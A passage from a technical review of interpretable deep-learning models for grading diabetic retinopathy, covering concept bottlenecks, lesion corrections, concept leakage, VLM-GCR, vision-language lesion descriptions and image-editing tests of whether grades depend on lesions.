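A table in *Predicting Risk of Developing Diabetic Retinopathy using Deep Learning* (2020) converts the lesions that EyePACS graders recorded into grades. Hemorrhages and microaneurysms make an eye moderate if they are less extensive than in reference photograph 2A, and severe if they match or exceed it. IRMA has a similar boundary, reference photograph 8A. Any of these lesions can be "present" on either side of its boundary, so the grade depends on the amount as well as the presence.

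The corrections to misgraded photographs fit this explanation. If all 18 newly correct grades had been 2 or 3, balanced accuracy would have risen by about 6 points, assuming the test set had the same mix of grades as FGADR. It rose by 13.4 points, so several of them must have been grades 0, 1 or 4, which have fewer photographs, so each correct grade raises balanced accuracy more. These are also the grades for which the presence of lesions usually determines the grade.

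But a list that can't separate two grades doesn't explain why corrections turned about 20 right grades into wrong ones. One possible reason is the way Storås and Sundgaard entered the true values. Their logistic regression had learned from continuous scores, so instead of "yes" or "no" they entered the 99th percentile of the scores in the training data for a lesion that was present, and the 1st percentile for one that was absent.

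Suppose the hemorrhage score is typically 1 in grade 2 eyes and 4 in grade 3 eyes, with a 99th percentile of 6. An eye with one faint hemorrhage scores −0.5, so the model classifies hemorrhages as absent but still assigns grade 2 because of the exudates. Changing the score to 6 correctly marks hemorrhages as present, but that value is typical of an eye with far more of them, so the correction may raise the grade to 3.

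Koh and colleagues found several conditions under which corrections help less, and all of them apply here. Corrections helped less with sequential training than with independent training. They also helped less when the grade predictor was linear than when it was a small neural network, a difference Koh and colleagues could not explain. In a test on bird photographs, they replaced scores with percentiles, and they suspected that this arbitrary choice partly caused the weaker results. A version that passed on probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its error rate before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

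The list of lesions also omits bleeding in front of the retina or into the vitreous, which is enough for grade 4. If the model wrongly predicts neovascularization in an eye with such bleeding, the error may produce the right grade, and correcting it would remove the model's strongest evidence for grade 4. A test set with FGADR's proportions would have about 29 grade 4 photographs, of which at most about five would have annotated neovascularization, so such corrections could account for some of the lost grades.

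Presence-only labels are therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the experiment can't show how large a part. A researcher could calculate the highest accuracy these labels allow by finding the most common grade for each combination of the six lesions in FGADR, counting the photographs with that grade, and dividing the total by the number of photographs. No model given only the true presence of those lesions could do better on the same photographs. If that limit were around 60%, the labels would be the main obstacle, while a limit of 80% would point to the training method or the percentiles.

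Concepts that measure amounts would be a more direct remedy. The knee findings in Koh and colleagues' experiment had severity levels, which may be one reason corrections helped there. *ORBIT‐AMD*, a bottleneck model for macular degeneration, uses estimated areas and volumes for some concepts, including drusen and fluid. FGADR's cluster outlines can't provide counts, but they could provide the area of hemorrhage in each quadrant.

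### The Lesion Aware Transformer and VLM-GCR

More recent models keep the lesion step but give the grade predictor more than one number per lesion. The Concept-based Lesion Aware Transformer (CLAT; Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. It learns to recognize lesions from labels for whole photographs, then computes the diagnosis using attention, which weights its representation of each lesion by relevance. A doctor can correct the lesion predictions. *Lesion-Aware Transformers for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a similarly named model that is designed to find lesions without lesion annotations, so it has no labelled concepts for a doctor to correct.

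*Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents VLM-GCR, which adds information about which lesions tend to occur together. Its six concepts are hard exudates, soft exudates, hemorrhages, microaneurysms, vitreous hemorrhage and vitreous opacity. They do not include IRMA, venous beading or neovascularization.

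The model first converts the photograph into a list of features. It then uses them to compute two lists of numbers for each lesion, one representing its presence and the other its absence. The model also makes a provisional estimate of the grade.

The provisional grade determines the lesion graph, in which each lesion is a node and each connection shows how often two lesions occur together. Xu and colleagues calculate a separate table of these frequencies for every grade:

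M(k)ᵢⱼ = share of training photographs at grade *k* that show both lesion *i* and lesion *j*

For a new photograph, the model averages the tables, weighting each by the provisional probability of its grade. Suppose microaneurysms and hemorrhages occur together in 10% of grade 1 photographs and 80% of grade 2 photographs, and the provisional probabilities of these grades are 0.3 and 0.7. The connection between the two lesions then has a starting strength of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59.

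Over three rounds, the model updates each lesion's representation with information from the others, giving more weight to those with stronger connections to it. The model then predicts the probability of each lesion and uses it to mix that lesion's "present" and "absent" representations. If the probability of hemorrhages is 0.7, the mixture is 70% "present" and 30% "absent". The model uses the mixtures for all six lesions to produce the final grade.

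These mixtures can encode much more than whether a lesion is present. They could reflect how extensive the hemorrhages are, which would help separate grade 2 from grade 3, but they could also contain information about the grade that is unrelated to the named lesion, known as concept leakage. For example, new vessels without vitreous bleeding have no concept, so the model could recognise such an eye as grade 4 only from other signs or from concept leakage.

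Xu and colleagues trained VLM-GCR both with and without human lesion labels. The version without them gets its labels from other models. GPT-4.1 estimates how often lesions occur together at each grade. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each describe every training photograph, given its true grade, while a segmentation network marks possible lesions. VLM-GCR combines the three sources, adjusting their weights for each photograph, and treats a lesion as present if the combined score is at least 0.4.

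Combining sources was important because GPT-4.1 alone tended to report lesions that were not there. Xu and colleagues measured lesion prediction on DDR by AUC, the chance that a photograph with a lesion receives a higher score than one without it. The average AUC was 89.7% with the full procedure, 82.1% when they merged the three sources without adjusting the weights, and 93.5% with human labels. Even without human lesion labels, the procedure depends indirectly on lesion annotation, because the segmentation network had already learned to outline lesions. *Interpretable Few-Shot Retinal Disease Diagnosis with Concept-Guided Prompting of Vision-Language Models* also uses GPT models, in this case to supply the concepts for diagnosis.

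VLM-GCR allows corrections at three levels:

- Changing a lesion prediction updates the grade, as in an ordinary bottleneck.
- Entering a known grade changes the lesion graph, which in turn changes the lesion predictions.
- Editing a connection in the graph can change both the lesion predictions and the grade.

In tests on DDR, grading improved as Xu and colleagues corrected more lesion predictions, and it remained better than that of a plain bottleneck with the same number of corrections. Entering the true grade also improved the lesion predictions. This could help annotate photographs that already have a grade, but predictions that change when someone enters a grade are not independent evidence for that grade.

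### Results on DDR and MFIDDR

Xu and colleagues compared the models on 2,334 photographs from DDR and 34,452 from MFIDDR, a larger retinopathy dataset. Ophthalmologists labelled the lesions in MFIDDR's 25,848 training photographs, about 14 times the number of photographs in FGADR. The multi-task baseline predicts lesions and grades from shared features but does not use its lesion predictions to determine the grade. The concept embedding model (CEM) has paired representations like those in VLM-GCR but no lesion graph. F1 here is an average over the grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

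| Model | Accuracy, DDR | F1, DDR | Accuracy, MFIDDR | F1, MFIDDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 81.3% | 71.4% | 73.7% | 55.2% |
| Plain bottleneck | 80.8% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 55.9% |
| CEM | 81.6% | 71.7% | 74.1% | 56.4% |
| CLAT | 82.3% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 56.1% |
| VLM-GCR | 83.1% | 73.6% | 75.5% | 56.8% |
| VLM-GCR without human lesion labels | 81.8% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 55.9% |

This comparison isolates the bottleneck's effect better than the one on FGADR, because all the models used the same photographs and the same underlying network, VGG16. The plain bottleneck's accuracy was 0.5 points below the multi-task model's on DDR and 0.7 points below on MFIDDR. So most of the 11.7-point gap in Storås and Sundgaard's study may come from other differences, such as the training data. However, the loss here may be small partly because of leakage, which lets a bottleneck keep information that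 its lesion names do not describe.

The plain bottleneck lost more on DDR by F1, scoring 67.8% against 71.4%. CEM recovered that loss by replacing each lesion's single number with a longer representation. A single number per lesion may have been too little to grade from, but the longer representation could also have let through more unrelated information. On MFIDDR, the same change raised F1 by only about 0.4 points.

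VLM-GCR leads CLAT on DDR by only 0.8 points of accuracy, or about four photographs in a test set of about 467 (20% of 2,334). Accuracy also varied by about 1 point between training runs with different random starting points. VLM-GCR's 1.15-point lead on MFIDDR is more convincing because it amounts to about 99 of the 8,604 test photographs. But every model was given the same underlying network, so CLAT's results may not reflect the best version of its design.

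Removing the lesion graph lowered VLM-GCR's AUC on DDR from 94.7% to 93.6% for grades and from 93.5% to 92.2% for lesions. A graph that ignored the provisional grade recovered about half of the loss for grades and a quarter for lesions. The graph therefore accounts for only a small part of the model's performance.

All the models also received images only 224 pixels wide. A microaneurysm spans about two pixels at that size, so the models may predict microaneurysms partly from other signs of disease.

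### Grading models that use lesions without a bottleneck

Many models that use lesion predictions also give the grade predictor information from the rest of the photograph. *Robust Collaborative Learning of Patch-level and Image-level Annotations for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2020) describes a network that detects lesions in small patches and combines the resulting map with features from the whole image just before grading. *HierarchiRetina* (2026) takes lesion masks from a segmentation network, multiplies their contribution by a learned number that starts at zero, and adds the result to the image features. The network therefore begins as an ordinary image classifier and uses the masks only if training moves that number away from zero.

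This protects the grade from bad masks, but it weakens the explanation. If a doctor deletes a false hemorrhage from the mask, the image features may still contain whatever the segmentation network mistook for a hemorrhage, and the grade may not change. Koh and colleagues call this direct route from image to grade a side channel, and note that it prevents anyone from cleanly correcting a single concept. They see a use for it when the list of concepts is incomplete, as FGADR's is for bleeding in front of the retina. A model with a side channel could recognise that bleeding, but its lesion predictions would no longer fully account for its grades.

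## Do the lesions a model reports reflect what it used to grade?

Because of leakage, the lesion predictions in a concept bottleneck can contain information beyond the lesions they are named for. A model's list of lesions can therefore be accurate but misleading as an explanation of the grade.

### How a single number can signal the grade

Suppose a test set has 50 eyes at grade 2 and 50 at grade 3, and all 100 have hemorrhages. A bottleneck predicts 0.6 for hemorrhages in every grade 2 eye and 0.9 in every grade 3 eye. Both values are above 0.5, so a doctor reads "hemorrhages present" for every eye, which is correct. The grade predictor can still separate the two grades perfectly with a threshold at 0.75.

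Grade 3 eyes may have more hemorrhages, which could explain the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. A doctor would consider the number relevant, even though the label records only whether any are present. But the higher value could also come from IRMA elsewhere in the retina, or from the look of photographs taken at a clinic that sees severe cases. The model would report the same lesion and grade whatever the cause.

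Leakage can also make a doctor's correct answer harmful. If she confirms the model's finding of hemorrhages in a grade 2 eye by changing their value from 0.6 to 1, the value crosses the threshold and the grade wrongly rises to 3.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in cancer care. A model recommends treatment from features of a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If no concept covers spread, training can make the model's score for tumour appearance reflect signs of spread too. FGADR's six lesions do not include bleeding in front of the retina, so a model trained on them could similarly mix signs of that bleeding into its scores for those six.

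### Measuring and reducing leakage

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. Parisini and colleagues use it to define two kinds of leakage:

Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

- *I* is the mutual information between the two quantities in brackets.
- *Cᵢ* is the true label for lesion *i*, and *Ĉᵢ* is the model's prediction for it.
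- *Cⱼ* is the true label for a different lesion.
- *Y* is the true grade.

In the example, the true label is "present" for every eye, so it provides 0 bits about the grade. The prediction provides 1 bit, enough to distinguish two equally common grades. If only 80% of the eyes in each grade had the expected value and the rest had the other one, the prediction would still provide about 0.28 bits. Inter-concept leakage would occur if, for instance, the microaneurysm prediction contained more information about hemorrhages than the true microaneurysm label does.

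Parisini and colleagues demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the correct answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When they trained the concept predictor and the final predictor separately and passed only yes-or-no values between them, the predictions for the first concept closely followed its true labels, apart from some uncertain cases. When they trained both parts jointly and gave the concept labels very little weight, the predictions for that concept followed the final answer more closely than the concept's true labels. They attribute leakage to weak concept training, missing concepts, representations that can hold too much information, and a final predictor of the wrong form.

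High grading accuracy does not rule out leakage. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced meaningful concepts with random strings of letters and still reached more than 85% accuracy on everyday images from 100 classes. Their models computed concept scores as weighted sums of activations and class scores as weighted sums of concept scores. Each class score was therefore also a weighted sum of activations, so the concept names made little difference. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a classifier can reconstruct a network's activations from a modest number of random concepts.

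Without restrictions, six lesion scores can easily encode the five grade scores a model needs, even though they are too few to reconstruct the thousand or more activations of a typical grading model. The lesion labels prevent the lesion scores from simply encoding the grade, but how well they do so depends on how strictly training enforces them.

The strictest remedy is to give the grade predictor only yes-or-no lesion predictions and to train it on true lesion labels. The lesion predictor's errors can still reveal the grade, although Parisini and colleagues treat such a model as free of leakage by definition. If the lesion predictor misses faint hemorrhages in 40% of the grade 2 eyes and in none of the grade 3 eyes, its yes-or-no predictions provide about 0.24 bits of information about the grade, while the true labels provide none. The grade predictor cannot learn to exploit these errors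 because it is trained on true labels.

### The argument that some leakage is benign

This remedy costs accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a list complete if the image adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

where *X* is the image and *C* is the full list of true concepts. A list of which retinal lesions are present fails this test, because two eyes with identical lists can be grade 2 and grade 3. On photographs of birds, Espinosa Zarlenga found that missing concepts did more damage to bottlenecks that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones.

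Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from this that some leakage is necessary in practice. It is benign if the model still predicts the concepts well and its answers improve as someone supplies the true concept values. Training can encourage this by also penalising wrong answers the model gives when every concept is set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga had earlier led the development of concept embedding models, which Parisini and colleagues say leak task information by design.

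One objection to leakage is that a user can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, whether it leaks or not. This reply is less convincing for retinopathy. A model that grades from six yes-or-no lesions may grade badly because the list is incomplete, but those six answers fully explain the grade it gives. If the model leaks, they explain only part of that grade.

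Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges that leakage can help a model exploit accidental patterns in the training data, but considers this a weakness of neural networks in general, not of bottlenecks specifically. This distinction matters little to a doctor deciding whether to trust a list of lesions.

Despite what their titles suggest, both sides rely on the same test, which is how well a bottleneck performs under correction. Parisini and colleagues regard this performance as the only robust indicator of a bottleneck's interpretability, and defend their leakage scores partly by showing that the scores predict it. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the test to argue that leaky models can be acceptable. Both arguments therefore depend heavily on what a successful correction shows.

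### Why a successful correction is not proof

A correction tests only the second half of the model, from the lesion values to the grade. It can work just as well when the model based its original prediction on something other than the lesion.

Training can also teach a model to behave differently with and without corrections. Developers of concept embedding models randomly replace some predictions with true values during training so that the models learn to respond to corrections. Such a model could follow a doctor's corrections but still grade uncorrected photographs largely from leaked information. An experiment with corrections therefore may not show whether the lesions the model reports for an uncorrected photograph reflect what it used to grade it.

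The size of the improvement is hard to interpret too. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, audited corrections on breast ultrasound scans and photographs of birds. They did not test retinal images. For each correction, they measured the change in the model's loss, the same kind of penalty that training minimises. Harm is the average increase, counting decreases as zero, and useful gain is the average decrease, counting increases as zero. The three quantities are linked by a simple sum:

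loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Consider three models, with invented numbers:

| Model | Loss before | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| B, which responds a third as strongly | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| C, which starts from worse predictions | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Models B and C both cause less harm than A, and C improves the most, but A makes the best predictions after correction.

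Lai and colleagues found both patterns in real models. On ultrasound, they compared training on the average loss across possible corrections with training on the worst-case loss. Starting from the same uncorrected predictions, the worst-case method reduced useful gain more than it reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, so the corrected predictions were worse. On birds, a penalty meant to prevent harmful corrections reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts, but the loss after correction also rose for all 80, almost entirely because the models' predictions were worse before correction.

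The audit tests whether less harm means better corrections, but does not measure faithfulness directly. It still weakens the case for using corrections as evidence of faithfulness, because a model can look better on a correction test by responding less to corrections or by starting from worse predictions.

A more direct check would be to round a bottleneck's own lesion predictions to "present" or "absent", enter them as corrections and recompute the grade. The list that the doctor reads would stay the same, so if many grades changed, they must have depended on differences between predictions that round to the same label, such as 0.6 and 0.9. Some of these differences might reflect the extent of a lesion, so the check would show how much the grade depends on unlisted information but would not identify it.

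### How VLM-GCR's lesion predictions can follow the grade

In VLM-GCR, the grade can reach the lesion predictions in several ways. One is the lesion graph, whose connections depend on the provisional grade.

In a simplified version, the score for hemorrhages is the direct evidence for them plus the evidence for microaneurysms multiplied by the strength of the connection between the two lesions. Suppose the direct evidence is −0.4, slightly against hemorrhages, and the evidence for microaneurysms is 1. If the provisional grade is 1 and the connection is 0.1, the score is −0.3, which converts to a probability of 0.43, and the model reports hemorrhages as absent. If the provisional grade is 2 and the connection is 0.8, the same evidence gives a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60, and the model reports them as present.

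Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with an eye that the model first graded as moderate, with probabilities of 0.32 for soft exudates and 0.48 for microaneurysms. An intervention that changed the grade to severe also raised both probabilities above 0.5, although the photograph was the same.

Information about the grade can also enter the lesion predictions through the training labels. In the version without human lesion labels, GPT-4.1 and Gemini help label the photographs and are given each one's true grade. Suppose 100 grade 3 photographs show no soft exudates, but the language models report them in 40 because severe disease often includes them. The network then learns to predict soft exudates from whatever distinguishes grade 3. It can apply this association to new photographs even though they come without a true grade.

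Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that consistent mistakes in concept labels are worse than random ones because they shift what the network learns, whereas random mistakes can cancel out over many images. Labels that follow the grade are a clear case of a consistent mistake. However, their analysis concerns a simpler kind of bottleneck, and they did not test retinal images.

Removing GPT-4.1 from the labelling procedure reduced the average AUC for lesions on DDR by 4.8 points, more than removing Gemini or the segmentation network did. GPT-4.1 therefore contributed useful information, but that information could have come from the photograph or from the grade in the prompt.

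Xu and colleagues trained the whole network jointly, giving the lesion penalty half the weight of the final grading penalty, and kept the version that graded the validation photographs most accurately. This also encourages the lesion representations to carry information that helps with grading, whether or not it describes the lesion.

High scores for lesion prediction don't rule out these effects, because the grade alone predicts lesions well. Of the 2,334 DDR photographs that Xu and colleagues used, 1,045 were grade 0. If a lesion appeared in half of the diseased eyes and in no healthy ones, a predictor given only whether each eye was diseased would reach an AUC of about 81% for that lesion. Making the graph depend on the grade raised lesion AUC by 1 point, but that gain could also come from the grade itself rather than from better lesion detection.

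To measure the effect in the graph, a researcher could keep the photograph fixed, enter each of the five grades in turn as the provisional grade, and count how many lesion predictions switch between present and absent. Any switch would be due to the grade alone. Xu and colleagues entered only true grades, so a second experiment could enter wrong ones to show how easily the same mechanism produces false lesions.

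The researcher could generate three sets of training labels by prompting the language models with the true grade, no grade or a random grade. Comparing these labels with human annotations would show whether the models add lesions typical of the grade they are given. The researcher would then train a network on each set and compare lesion accuracy within each grade, so that knowing the grade gives no advantage. DDR's lesion outlines would also allow comparisons between eyes with a similar area of hemorrhage.

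### Written lesion descriptions

Some systems explain a grade with a written description instead of a list of probabilities. In *From Pixels to Explanations*, Khokhar, Gravino and colleagues (2026) combined a grade, a heatmap and a short text. They trained and tested their grading models on the APTOS photographs. They then gave a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, each photograph, its predicted grade and the probabilities of all five grades. They compared a general model, LLaVA, with a medical version, LLaVA-Med.

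The instructions told the models to describe only clearly visible findings and not to invent lesions. But the prompt also included the predicted grade, so a model could write a plausible description from textbook knowledge. One published example does this, giving the predicted grade, moderate retinopathy, and adding that this grade "is characterized by the presence of microaneurysms and hemorrhages".

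Khokhar and colleagues scored the texts in three ways:

- **BERTScore** measures similarity in meaning to a reference text. APTOS has no written descriptions, so they wrote one template per grade. The template for severe disease, for example, mentions numerous hemorrhages, venous beading and cotton wool spots.
- **CLIPScore** measures how well the text matches the photograph, according to CLIP, a general-purpose model trained to match images with text.
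- **Coverage** is the share of ten terms, such as "microaneurysm", "exudate" and "optic disc", that appear anywhere in the text.

The scores were 0.072 for BERTScore (identical texts would score 1), about 0.34 for CLIPScore and 0.700 for coverage. LLaVA-Med had better coverage, while LLaVA was closer to the templates.

None of these scores measures whether the lesions named in the text are present in the eye. A text that repeats the template for the predicted grade would get an excellent BERTScore even if the photograph showed none of those lesions. Coverage also counts terms for findings that the text says are absent. In the example for a healthy eye, LLaVA listed six findings as absent, and its text contains seven of the ten terms, for a coverage of 0.7. The prompt had listed the same six findings in the same order.

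The text had no influence on the grade. The grading models finished before the vision-language model received any input, and replacing LLaVA with LLaVA-Med left every grading metric unchanged. The description therefore can't show how the grade was produced. It could serve as a second opinion on which lesions are visible, but it would be more independent if the vision-language model were asked for the lesions before being given the grade. Giving that model a false grade would show how much its findings depend on the prompt.

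There is little direct evidence on how often such models invent retinal lesions. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 invented lesions but do not report how often. Khokhar and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Wei and colleagues in which multimodal language models performed poorly on several basic tasks in reading fundus photographs. They also cite work by Cheng and colleagues showing that common image artefacts can make medical vision-language models less reliable. A useful test would compare each lesion in the text with expert annotations of the same photograph and report missed and invented lesions separately.

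### ConceptSMILE

One way to check a reported lesion is to hide parts of the photograph and see whether the report changes. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) did this for three concepts: lesions of any type, blood vessels and the optic disc. It used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and compared two ways of producing the concepts. MedSAM, a segmentation model for medical images, outlined the structures. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answered a fixed prompt about each one.

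The method divides each photograph into about seven regions and makes 50 versions of it, each with a different combination of regions blacked out. For each version, it records how much each concept's score changes from the original. It then fits a simpler model to predict these changes from which regions are hidden, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. This provides an estimate of how much each region affects each concept's score.

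Mollapour and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence a mask hides and how much the concept's score changes. A value of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the range over the four datasets and, in brackets, the number of datasets in which the correlation was statistically significant. The results use one of two ways of weighting the masked versions, and the other gave similar values.

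| Model | Lesions | Blood vessels | Optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 0.41 to 0.62 (2 of 4) | 0.13 to 0.50 (0 of 4) | 0.31 to 0.49 (1 of 4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.18 to 0.45 (0 of 4) | 0.58 to 0.71 (4 of 4) | 0.17 to 0.38 (0 of 4) |

Qwen's answers about vessels responded most consistently to the relevant parts of the photograph, while its answers about lesions had no significant link to the relevant parts in any dataset. Each dataset had only ten photographs, so the test could easily have missed a weak link.

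MedSAM's lesion scores responded more clearly, but the regions that mattered most to them were often not where the lesions were. A measure of this overlap, on which 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for lesions and from 0.62 to 0.76 for vessels. (Several of the corresponding accuracy figures for Qwen are identical to figures in a different results table, apparently because of a copying error, so they can't support a comparison.)

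Mollapour and colleagues also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of each explanation stayed the same. With a date, the overlap for lesions was 0.98 or higher for Qwen and between 0.43 and 0.60 for MedSAM. Qwen's stability is not a reason to trust its lesion answers, because they were only weakly linked to the lesion evidence, and a model that gave the same answer about lesions for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

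The masks were also too coarse to reveal much about individual lesions. Each region covers about a seventh of the photograph, far more than a microaneurysm. Hiding a region removes vessels and healthy retina along with any lesions, and leaves a black patch unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. The study pooled all lesion types, so it can't separate the effect of hemorrhages from that of exudates.

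ConceptSMILE tests the step from the photograph to the reported lesion, which corrections do not test, but it does not test any grading decision. Neither MedSAM nor Qwen assigned a grade in the study, and Mollapour and colleagues state that their results do not prove that a concept causes a model's output. Applying the same masks to a concept bottleneck and recording both its lesion predictions and its grade would also test the step from lesions to grade. If hiding the hemorrhages removed them from the list but left the grade unchanged, and no other listed lesion could account for that grade, the grade would probably depend on something the list leaves out.

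## Does the grade change when lesions are added to or removed from the image?

Because retinal lesions tend to appear together, a correlation between hard exudates and a model's grades can't show whether the model uses the exudates. Painting the exudates out of a photograph and having the model grade it again is a more direct test, because the other lesions stay unchanged. If the grade falls, the model must have responded either to something in the painted area or to the painting itself.

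Editing the image also avoids the problem of a CAV mixing different lesions. Unlike concept correction, it changes the photograph, which then passes through the whole model.

### Measuring the effect of a lesion

Painting over any part of a retina might change a model's output, so a fair test needs a second edit that covers an equal area of healthy retina. The effect of a lesion is the mean drop in the output when a researcher removes that lesion alone, minus the mean drop when the researcher removes the healthy area instead:

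effect = mean of [s(x) − s(x_L)] − mean of [s(x) − s(x_H)] = mean of [s(x_H) − s(x_L)]

- *s* is the model's output, such as the score for one grade.
- *x* is the original photograph.
- *x_L* is the same photograph with all lesions of one type painted over.
- *x_H* is the same photograph with an equal area of healthy retina painted over.

The original output cancels out, so the effect is the mean difference between the model's outputs on two edited versions of each photograph. In the example below, the output is the average of the five grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

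| Eye | Original | Hemorrhages painted over | Healthy retina painted over | Difference between the edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Painting over the hemorrhages lowers the output by 0.6 on average, but painting over healthy retina also lowers it by 0.15, so the effect of hemorrhages is 0.45. Without the second edit, the experiment would have overstated this effect by a third. The average also doesn't show that hemorrhages have no effect in eye 2, perhaps because another lesion is enough to keep the grade high.

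Adding a lesion shows whether it is enough to change the grade, but only removing it shows whether the grade depends on it. If adding hemorrhages to an image of a healthy eye raises the grade, removing them from an eye that also has IRMA may still leave the grade unchanged. Additions need a control too, such as a patch of healthy retina pasted into the same place.

### Painting over lesions in several rounds

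González-Gonzalo, Liefers and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative augmentation of visual evidence for weakly-supervised lesion localization*, painted over lesions to find others that a heatmap had missed. Their network gives each photograph a score that rises with severity, and a threshold separates grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 to 4. For each photograph above the threshold, a program computes a heatmap, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score. The program fills the areas that are brightest on the heatmap with colours from their surroundings and runs the network again. It repeats these steps until the score falls below the threshold or it has done 20 rounds.

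The final map adds up the heatmaps from every round, with less weight on later ones. An area that first appears in the third round counts about 30% as much as one from the first. González-Gonzalo and colleagues tested the maps on 75 DIARETDB1 photographs that the network had placed above the threshold. The table gives the share of annotated lesions that the maps marked using the best overall heatmap method, at an average of 10 false marks per photograph.

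| Lesion | First heatmap | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhages | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Microaneurysms | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Hard exudates | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Soft exudates | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Soft exudates gained the most, which suggests that the network can respond to them once more influential lesions are gone. Severe eyes also needed more rounds, which would happen if several lesions could each keep the output high. But the program chooses a separate brightness threshold for each heatmap, so it marks some area in every round, even if no remaining area matters much.

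The program keeps painting until the output falls or the rounds run out, so the fall in the output is not a finding either. González-Gonzalo and colleagues report no comparison with painting over healthy retina. They could have painted over equally large healthy areas in the same eyes and counted how often the output crossed the threshold. If it crossed nearly as often as it did when lesions were painted over, the painting itself, rather than the removal of lesions, would explain much of the change.

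The 2026 test on RETFound compared removing lesions with changing the background, but the background changes were broad, so they did not control for the size of the area changed.

### Drawing retinas from a detector's activations

Other researchers have generated whole images instead of painting over parts of them. Niu, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Pathological Evidence Exploration in Deep Retinal Image Diagnosis*, studied o_O, a network that finished among the top three in a 2015 retinopathy grading competition. They proceeded in five steps:

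1. They ran a photograph of a diseased eye through o_O and recorded its activations.
2. They found that 6 of the 1,024 numbers in a late layer were enough to predict the grade about as well as the full network.
3. They traced these six numbers back through the network to the pixels behind them, which mostly lay on lesions.
4. They cut out the activations around each lesion and called the result a pathological descriptor.
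5. They trained a generator to draw a retina around a map of another eye's blood vessels. A penalty made o_O's activations at chosen positions match the descriptors.

Five ophthalmologists scored 560 generated images from 1 to 10, without knowing whether each image came from this method or an older generator. The new images averaged 4.21 for the realism of the retina and 3.37 for the realism of the lesions, compared with 2.91 and 2.53 for the older ones. They also averaged higher for severity, at 3.08 compared with 2.53. These scores are fairly low, but the ophthalmologists did not score any real photographs for comparison.

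Niu and colleagues varied the number of microaneurysms, generated 200 images for each number, and graded them with the model o_O. The predicted severity rose as microaneurysms were added. When they trained the generator without the penalty on o_O's activations, the predicted severity was 0.

Niu, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Detection and Retinal Image Generation*, introduced a faster version called Patho-GAN. It takes the descriptors as input, so one trained generator can draw new combinations of lesions in less than a second. For 27 IDRiD photographs, they either removed some or all of the descriptors or copied them up to five times. The severity that o_O predicted again rose with the number of lesions. With no descriptors, the lesions almost disappeared from the generated images.

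### Does the comparison with Koch's postulates hold?

Both papers compare the procedure to Koch's postulates, a set of criteria for showing that a microbe causes a disease. The activations correspond to the microbe, and the vessel map corresponds to the healthy subject.

| Koch's postulate | Counterpart in the experiments | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The microbe occurs in diseased subjects but not in healthy ones | The traced activations appear on lesions but not on normal retina | The activations miss large lesions |
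| Researchers can isolate the microbe and grow it in a pure culture | Each descriptor holds the activations around one lesion | The cut-out area may include other signs |
| The microbe causes disease in a healthy subject | The generator draws lesions on a new vessel map, and o_O predicts more severe disease | The same detector helped train the generator |
| Researchers can isolate the same microbe again from that subject | The drawn lesions produce similar activations in o_O | Training rewards this match |

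The analogy fails mainly at the third step. The generator was trained until o_O responded as intended, whereas an injected animal isn't trained to show the symptoms an experimenter expects. The training matched o_O's activations in 2018 and its severity score for the original photograph in 2021. The generator could meet either target partly by adding a faint texture that affects o_O but that no ophthalmologist would notice. So the rise in o_O's severity score doesn't show that the visible lesions caused it.

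The experiments show that o_O's activations contain enough information to draw several recognisable kinds of lesion. This is stronger evidence that the network detects lesions than that its grade depends on them.

Niu and colleagues also found that Patho-GAN left out large exudates and hemorrhages. They conclude that o_O can predict severity without detecting these lesions, since microaneurysms are enough for a diagnosis. But an eye with only microaneurysms is grade 1 on the international scale. Another possible explanation is that the tracing method responds better to small, sharp spots than to broad, even areas. Painting large hemorrhages out of real photographs and grading the edited images with o_O would help distinguish these explanations.

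### StylEx

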